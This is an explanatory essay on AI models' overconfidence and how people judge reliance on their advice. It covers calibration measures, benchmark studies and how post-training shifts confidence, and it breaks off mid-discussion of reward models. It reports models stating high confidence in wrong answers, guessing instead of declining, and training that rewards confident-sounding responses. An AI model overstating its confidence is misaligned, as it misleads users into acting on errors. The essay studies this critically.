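# Overconfident AI models and the difficulty of knowing how much to rely on their advice

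## What it means to rely on AI advice to the right degree

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for advice on symptoms, contracts, computer code, savings and relationships, and then have to decide how far to follow it. Researchers use the word "reliance" for what people do with the advice. People who rely on a model too much act on its mistakes, while those who rely on it too little lose good help or redo work that was already correct. To judge how much to rely on an answer, people need some idea of how likely it is to be correct, and the most readily available clue is how sure it sounds.

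An AI tool's confident tone can be a worthless clue to whether its advice is right. Suppose a mathematician gives the tool two unsolved problems and gets back two proofs in the same assured prose, one correct and the other with an error in one step. Nothing in the wording distinguishes them, so the mathematician has to check both. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, complained of this in an interview with Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* ("The Edge of Mathematics", 24 February 2026), quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026). Tao said that an AI tool usually gives no good indication of its confidence, or "it will always say, I'm completely certain that this is true". He did not object to tentative ideas as long as they were flagged as tentative.

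Mathematicians have a way around this problem. In OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), Tao recommends formal verification, in which software such as Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically, so it no longer matters how confident the proof's author was. No comparable software can check advice about a rash or a tenancy agreement. The philosopher Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that a tool could report its confidence accurately and still be wrong, and that readers often cannot spot the errors at a glance. People would still need to check answers if AI reported its confidence accurately, but they would know which ones to check first.

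### The argument in four premises

Tao's complaint concerns one profession. Its general form is an argument about everyone who asks a model for advice:

1. The confidence that models express does not match their accuracy.
2. People take that confidence at face value.
3. People cannot check a model's true confidence.
4. People cannot check the quality of their own reliance.

Therefore people cannot know how much to rely on AI advice.

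Each of the four premises needs a separate test, because any of them could be false or only partly true, and the consequences would differ. If models' confidence did match their accuracy, people could sensibly take it at face value. If people discounted confident answers by about the right amount, exaggerated confidence would do little damage. If people had access to a model's true confidence, they could correct for the exaggeration case by case, and if they had a reliable record of their own past choices, they could learn to correct for it from experience.

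Claims about models and claims about people also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can compare a model's confidence with its accuracy using only a set of questions with known answers, but developers seldom publish the comparison. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such comparison in any of them, though they say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. Testing claims about people requires experiments with people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for instance, participants who never learned whether the advice had been correct did not significantly adjust their reliance to how good the model was.

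### Two kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean two things. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer says or sounds that it is: a number ("I am 80% sure"), a choice of words, or a tone. Phrases that signal doubt, such as "I think" or "probably", are hedges, and "I don't know" is an abstention. Internal confidence is how sure the model is by its own workings. One measure of it comes from the way models write. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer of *T* tokens is the product of the probabilities *q* of the tokens chosen, each given the question and the tokens before it:

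$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684, the product of the three. Longer answers score lower because their product includes more probabilities, so researchers often compare answers of different lengths by taking the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. In this example, the root is 0.88. Internal confidence can also be measured by how often a model repeats an answer. If it gives the same answer in eight of ten attempts, its internal confidence in that answer is about 80%.

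Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities may track its accuracy well while its stated percentages do not, or the reverse. People who use a chatbot see only the text, and they form their own confidence in the answer as they read. The difference between their confidence and the model's internal confidence is the calibration gap. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) regard this gap as a risk wherever important decisions rest on a model's answers.

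### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident if it is lower, and the difference between the two measures by how much.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
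| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 15 points. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* answers into *M* groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group *G*, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps by group size:

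$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|G_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(G_m) - \text{conf}(G_m)\bigr|$$

Here that gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, the same figure as the overconfidence, because the model is overconfident in both groups. If four of the five answers at 60% had been right, the ECE would still be 0.15, but overall accuracy would be 80% and the model would be underconfident by 5 points. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also changes with the choice of groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify that choice.

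The Brier score avoids grouping. It codes each answer *y* as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and averages the squared distance from the stated probability:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum for the ten answers in the table is 2.25, which divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225.

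Calibration alone is not enough to make confidence useful. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to follow. The model lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model that always assigns 70% scores 0.5, no better than chance. The model in the table scores 0.71.

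Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that AUROC is less useful in deployment than calibration because a model could inflate all its confidences equally and keep the same score. This understates AUROC's value to people taking advice, who can use a record of past answers to correct poor calibration but can't add missing discrimination by relabelling confidences. If the model in the table had given 60%, its overall accuracy, as its confidence on all ten questions, its ECE would fall to zero, but its Brier score would rise to 0.24 because its confidence would no longer separate its better answers from its worse ones. If instead someone who knew its record relabelled its 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%, the ECE would again be zero and the Brier score would drop to 0.20.

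### Reliance and its errors

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research from before chatbots, on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. It distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and later work has kept that distinction. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. People relied on these machines both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

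Lee and See give three criteria for trust in a system. Trust should match what the system can do, it should rise and fall enough when the system's capability does, and it should be specific to particular functions and moments. They call the first criterion calibration too, though here it is a property of the person. A person who trusts a chatbot equally on French grammar and tax law does not meet the third criterion, even if their overall level of trust is about right.

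When advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows or overrides it, there are four possible outcomes. The names in brackets come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Under-reliance (detrimental override) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective override) |

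How often people follow an AI's advice is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They can reach 100% accuracy if they override only the wrong recommendations, but they end up at 33.3% if they override only right ones. Appropriate reliance, measured as the share of trials on which people follow right advice or reject wrong advice, can also mislead. The advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was right on 75% of trials, so a participant who followed all of it without reading it would have scored 75%. Richer interfaces in that experiment changed how often people followed the AI but had no detectable effect on their ability to tell good advice from bad.

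Reliance is also hard to judge when the person and the model agree, because someone who had already reached the same answer has not relied on the model in any interesting sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten apply the table to every trial, while another ten count only trials where exactly one of the person's first answer and the advice was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. It also distinguishes between the loss from relying too much or too little and the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases.

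A made-up example shows why the separation matters. A person and a model disagree on ten questions, each with two possible answers. The model is 90% likely to be right on six of them, and the person is 75% likely to be right on the other four. The best policy is to follow the model on only those six, which gives 8.4 right answers on average. Following the model on all ten gives 6.4, so over-reliance loses two right answers. A third policy also follows the model six times, but on the four questions where the person is more likely to be right and only two of the others. It gives 3.2 right answers, fewer than the 3.6 the person would get by ignoring the model, even though it follows the model as often as the best policy does.

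A deeper problem with the table is that nobody can fill it in until the truth is known. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applicants with identical files and identical AI recommendations, one of whom later defaults while the other repays. By the table, following the advice was appropriate in one case and over-reliance in the other, though no lender could have told the applicants apart. The paper also imagines a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, deferring still counts as a mistake under the table. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. The table is still a good way to count errors over many decisions in experiments where researchers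 have the answers, but a person deciding whether to follow one piece of advice needs a rule based on probabilities.

Neither scheme covers personal and moral questions that may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, because "right" and "accuracy" then have no clear meaning. People can still rely on a model badly when they ask such questions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a user who accepts flattering or biased career advice without thinking it over. But the argument about confidence is clearest and easiest to test where answers can turn out wrong.

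### When to follow advice

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their answer as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not.

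Advice has the same structure. Let *B* be the gain from following advice that is right and *C* the loss from following advice that is wrong, both compared with what the person would otherwise have done. If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, the expected value of following it is

$$pB - (1-p)C = p(B+C) - C$$

which is above zero when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with *C* in place of *H*. When a mistake costs as much as a success gains, the threshold is 50%. At three times as much it is 75%, and at nine times as much, 90%.

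Suppose a traveller plans to buy a transit visa and asks a model whether she needs one. The model answers, with 98% confidence, that she does not. If it is right, she saves €100. If it is wrong, the airline turns her away and she is €900 worse off, so *C* = 9*B* and her threshold is 90%. If the 98% is accurate, the expected value of following the advice is 0.98 × €100 − 0.02 × €900 = +€80, or +0.80*B*. But if the answers this model gives at 98% confidence are right only 82% of the time, the expected value is 0.82 × €100 − 0.18 × €900 = −€80, or −0.80*B*. Each percentage point of overconfidence lowers the actual expected value by €10, so the 16-point gap lowers it by €160.

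The same overconfidence would have been harmless if the stakes had been lower. If a mistake cost her only €100, the threshold would be 50%, and she should follow the advice whether it was 82% or 98% likely to be right. Overconfidence changes a decision when the threshold lies between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and the threshold is higher when mistakes do more harm.

Overconfidence can also lead people to skip checks they should make. Suppose the traveller could settle the question by calling the consulate, which would cost her €50 in time and charges. If the model's 98% were accurate, calling first would be worth €98 − €50 = €48, less than the €80 from following the advice without calling, so she would be right not to call. If the true figure is 82% but she believes the 98%, she will skip a call worth €82 − €50 = €32 and follow advice that carries an expected loss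 of €80.

A model could in principle apply the threshold itself and abstain below it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes tests that tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, which matches the traveller's ratio. The paper concedes that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. Someone settling a pub quiz argument wants the model's best guess even at 55% confidence, but the traveller does not. One built-in cut-off cannot suit them both, so each would have to tell the model what is at stake.

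A numerical confidence lets each of them apply a different threshold, provided they know how often the model is right at that confidence. If the traveller knew that this model is right 82% of the time when its stated confidence is 98%, she would see that its answer falls short of her 90% threshold and would call the consulate. The exaggeration would then do her no harm. She needs to know how stated confidence corresponds to accuracy for this model and this kind of question.

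## How closely models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, most of them from 2024 and 2025, how likely each of their answers was to be right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, making them overconfident by nine percentage points. The prompts usually had the model reason before answering, and they asked for a probability that honestly reflected the chance of being right, which ordinary chatbot answers don't include.

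The models were not overconfident on everything. This table averages the 11 models' results on each of the study's six sets of questions.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
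| LifeEval (predicting lifespans) | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| HaluEval (rating ready-made answers) | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |

Weighted by number of questions, these results average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, both lower than the headline figures but with the same nine-point gap. For HaluEval, unlike the other tests, the researchers showed each model an answer, told it the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were correct.

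The difficulty of the logic puzzles depended on the model. Four models solved at least 95% of them, and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o was badly overconfident, getting 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, while o3 was underconfident, getting 97% right with an average confidence of 82%.

The researchers excluded some questions and answers, which could affect these numbers. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. The results therefore leave out some of the models' most cautious replies.

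### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. The table suggests that models behave similarly, but it can't show that difficulty is the cause, because logic puzzles and science questions differ in many ways besides difficulty.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the task harder. The researchers can calculate the true probability for any prediction from the US Social Security Administration's life tables:

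$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here *k* is the predicted age, *r* is the margin, *S*ᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Researchers can therefore judge a model against a known probability instead of one person's actual age at death.

With a one-year margin, the hardest level, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, the easiest level, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between these two levels, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by 46.

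That weak response is enough to produce errors in both directions. Suppose confidence follows accuracy along a straight line, *c* = *a* + *b* × accuracy, with *b* between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{overconfidence} = c - \text{accuracy} = a - (1-b)\times\text{accuracy}$$

which falls as accuracy rises and eventually becomes negative. A line through the two LifeEval results has *b* = 0.56 and crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%. The crossing point differs between tasks, since the same models were still overconfident on true-or-false trivia at 82% accuracy.

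A model that estimates the difficulty of questions imprecisely will tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if it has no general bias toward high confidence. Michael and colleagues accept that this explains part of the nine-point average overconfidence they found, though they think models also lack knowledge without any sign that it is missing. The average therefore depends partly on the choice of questions. With more reading comprehension questions and fewer true-or-false ones, the same models would have looked better calibrated or even underconfident.

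Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an older experiment in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks, including identifying hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 sketches right, but it got fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 14. People were overconfident too, but they lowered their estimates after doing the task.

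### Reasoning models and chat models

On LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the true probability more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, was an extreme case, with an average confidence of 80%. Its overconfidence rose almost one point for every point the best achievable score fell, which means its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

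Some reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and could have been in their training data. Michael and colleagues used another model to check for this and found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed clear signs of it in only one answer, yet its calibration error was 0.040, lower than the 0.085 of GPT-4o, the best-calibrated chat model, which showed no clear signs of memorisation.

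The reasoning models' advantage over the chat models was much smaller on ordinary questions. Averaged across models, calibration error on science questions was 0.064 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the chat models. On reading comprehension, it was 0.14 and 0.16. Reasoning models can also be underconfident. On reading comprehension, o3 was right 98% of the time but its average confidence was 76%, so a person who needed 90% certainty would have checked many correct answers.

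### A test designed to separate knowing from guessing

Later models have a similarly mixed record. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 original multiple-choice questions, kept private so that the answers could not leak into training data. A quarter of the questions concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others ask for precise arithmetic or a particular word in a well-known book. The last 50 ask about facts that a model has no realistic way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered each question three times and gave a probability with each answer.

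Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A person who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse.

The comparison with guessing makes those five look worse calibrated than they were, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 55% scores 0.2475, much worse than the guesser. A more informative comparison is with the score each model would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right on 67% of questions and would have scored about 0.22 that way. Its actual score was better, at 0.191, so its stated confidence carried some useful information. Three others scored close to what they would have got that way. Only Flash-Lite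 did far worse, at 0.367 against 0.247, with a calibration error of 0.344. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, which is evidence against assuming that calibration improves with each release.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Models didn't always claim to be certain, and on the unknowable questions they generally lowered their confidence to about 25% and were right more often than that.

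The study's human baseline was one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, and their calibration error of 0.053 was lower than any model's. The two best models beat the volunteer's Brier score by about 0.002, less than their own variation from run to run. One person's results can't show whether models are better or worse calibrated than people in general.

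### Confidence in answers drawn from documents

People also ask models to find answers in their own files, where a model may answer wrongly because it missed a document. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on this task with an invented archive of credit memos, committee minutes, fund mandates and market notices. One model from each of six companies searched a folder of these documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition and the whole archive in the buried condition.

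The models stated at least 90% confidence in most of their answers. For those answers, the table compares average stated confidence with the share that were right.

| Model | Clean: stated | Clean: right | Buried: stated | Buried: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.9% | 85.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 97.6% | 85.6% | 97.4% | 78.2% |
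| Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had a stated confidence of about 98% and an accuracy of about 82% with both clean and buried documents. The models from Google and Meta had similar gaps. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated with clean documents but overconfident by about five points with buried ones. The two Chinese models' stated confidence was within two points of their accuracy in both conditions.

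The good results apply only to answers given with high confidence. Fable 5 gave 20 of its clean answers a confidence between 80% and 89%, and only 13 of them were right. On buried answers that came with a confidence number, it averaged 88% confidence and 81% accuracy. Its numbers still helped identify weak answers, since only one of the six buried answers below 60% was right. GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its clean answers a confidence of at least 90%, so its numbers were little help in deciding which ones to check.

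Sánchez also gave five of the six models an easier quiz about reading values from charts, and this time GPT-5.6-sol was better calibrated than Fable 5. Both models were right 97.1% of the time, but GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 97.9% and Fable 5's was 89.3%. GPT-5.6-sol stated roughly the same confidence in the archive as in the quiz, where it happened to match the model's accuracy.

The audit is small, and its scoring has known faults. Repeated runs of the same 41 questions are not independent, and even if they were, each model's accuracy in each condition would be uncertain by seven or eight points either way. The automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, such as a differently written date. A more lenient matcher changed 46 verdicts, all from wrong to right. Sánchez also found that two questions were defective and that a third required information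 it had not asked for, which favoured some models over others. These faults probably make the models look more overconfident than they are. Under a provisional rescoring, the share of wrong answers given with confidence of 80 or more in the buried condition fell from 72% to about 50%.

Grading errors can't easily explain GPT-5.6-sol's gap. The grader marked 21 of its 123 clean answers wrong, whereas a calibrated model with 98.5% confidence would have made about two mistakes. For grading errors to account for the difference, about 19 of those 21 verdicts would have to be wrong, but the 46 changed verdicts were spread over ten questions and all 12 combinations of model and condition. The exact size of the gap is much less certain. An independent replication would be valuable because Sánchez works for a company, Toryx, and argues for tracing each claim to its source, an approach he plans to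 develop further.

A model that scores well on one test may still be overconfident on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the two best Brier scores in ConfidenceBench, but in the document audit it was overconfident by 15 to 19 points on its high-confidence answers.

The language of the question can also affect calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages, and found a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. The gap also depends on the task, since stated confidence had little more error than token probabilities on AfriXNLI, another test in African languages.

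### Why a guessing rate does not measure calibration

The most widely reported figures on the newest models measure something else. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions in a benchmark called AA-Omniscience and lets them decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present it as a test of factual recall and "knowledge calibration". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

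$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest guessing rates, both 4%. This means they gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions they did not get right, and declined or partially answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its guessing rate was roughly 57%.

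Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, because when the firm introduced version 1.1 in October, it removed questions that had become too easy.

The rate can't show whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, because it uses no confidence figures and leaves out every right answer. It also doesn't show how often a model's answers are wrong.

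| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% |
| Model B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 43% |

Model A has the worse guessing rate, but its answers are much less likely to mislead people. If Model A stated 91% confidence with each answer and Model B stated 57%, both would be perfectly calibrated. If both stated 99%, both would be overconfident, but their guessing rates would not change.

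Real models, too, can know a lot and still guess often. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a guessing rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's figures imply that it attempted about 94% of the questions and got about 61% of those right.

Companies use "hallucination rate" for different measurements, which adds to the confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and then, within hours, as 2%. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. Without the definitions, a reader comparing these percentages could not tell how far to trust an answer.

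A model's guessing rate still helps people judge its answers. If the model declines whenever it lacks an answer, the fact that it answered is evidence that the answer is correct. With a model that nearly always answers, people lack this evidence and have only the answer's stated or apparent confidence to go on.

### The premise that survives

The measurements show that models' stated confidence often differs from their accuracy by enough to change a decision, but not that all models are overconfident. The size and direction of the error depend on the model, the task and how hard the question is for that model. Overconfidence is more common than underconfidence on hard questions, where models also make more mistakes. Several models were too cautious on easy questions.

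The stated-confidence results from these studies only cover models up to GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, and it would be unsafe to apply them to GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Higher accuracy alone would not show that a newer model's confidence is justified. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, but a model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy while always stating 98% confidence is still overconfident. Scale AI calculates a calibration error from stated confidence for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, although its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. Even a good result there would mainly describe performance on very hard questions.

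People also can't protect themselves by subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence figure, because a model can give the same figure for easy and hard questions. Suppose the traveller who needs 90% certainty about her visa hears of Sánchez's audit and treats every 98% from GPT-5.6-sol as 82%. If her question is as hard for the model as those in the archive, she will be right to call the consulate. If it is as easy as the chart quiz, the model's 98% is about right, and she will spend €50 checking an answer she could have followed.

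## How training makes models sound surer than they are

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with suitable responses, and human-feedback training adjusts it towards responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Many developers also add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers to problems that can be checked, such as those in mathematics. A base model's internal confidence tends to match how often it is right, and the later stages cause most of the mismatch. Studies disagree about which of those stages is responsible and whether they also make the confidence a model states less accurate.

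### Pretraining

During pretraining, a model incurs a loss of −ln *q* for each token, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose a model favours one option on each of many similar multiple-choice questions, and that option is right 60% of the time. If the model gives it a probability of *q*, and we treat the other options as one, the average loss is

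$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

For a model that is 60% accurate, the loss is 0.696 when its confidence *q* is 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 when *q* is 0.6. A model that is 70% confident can therefore lower its loss by becoming less confident, and pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to lower its loss.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this reasoning from single tokens to whole answers. A model can phrase one answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some that are tiny by current standards, with a billion parameters or fewer.

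Their explanation works only if a model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. It usually can't do that for a maths problem it solves step by step, and models were poorly calibrated on such problems. When base models reasoned through grade-school problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts at a problem ended in other answers.

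Good calibration doesn't stop a base model from making mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model that had to guess would give every possible date a low probability, so its probabilities would show that it was guessing. But the reader sees only a date, which looks the same whether its probability was 1% or 99%.

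### Internal confidence after pretraining

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that later training harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse.

Open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table averages the results for internal confidence.

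| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Tuning made the models right more often but more than tripled their calibration error. The chat format, which labels each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's, accounted for only a small part of the increase. Tuning here covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and human-feedback training.

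Two other studies separated the effects of instruction tuning and human-feedback training, and their results differ. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, put LLaMA-7B through both stages. Instruction tuning worsened its calibration, and human-feedback training did no significant further harm. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than one further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which was significantly miscalibrated. They expected this because instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, while preference training uses one that doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

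The result from Zhu and colleagues is weak evidence that human feedback is harmless. Their human-feedback stage used rankings produced by GPT-4 rather than by people. It also changed only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, which they had found limits the damage during instruction tuning.

Their evidence against instruction tuning is stronger. The damage to calibration generally grew with each pass through the examples, and it was worse with similar, machine-generated examples than with varied ones written by volunteers. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts good calibration only on material like the training data. A model can fit a small set of similar examples very closely and lose calibration on other material.

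### Reward models that favour high confidence

Human-feedback training often relies on a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how much people would like them. It learns from pairs of responses in which a rater preferred one, and its loss for each pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}})$$

where *R* is the score it gives to a response and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Accuracy matters only as far as it affects raters' choices, so anything else that affects them can earn a reward too.

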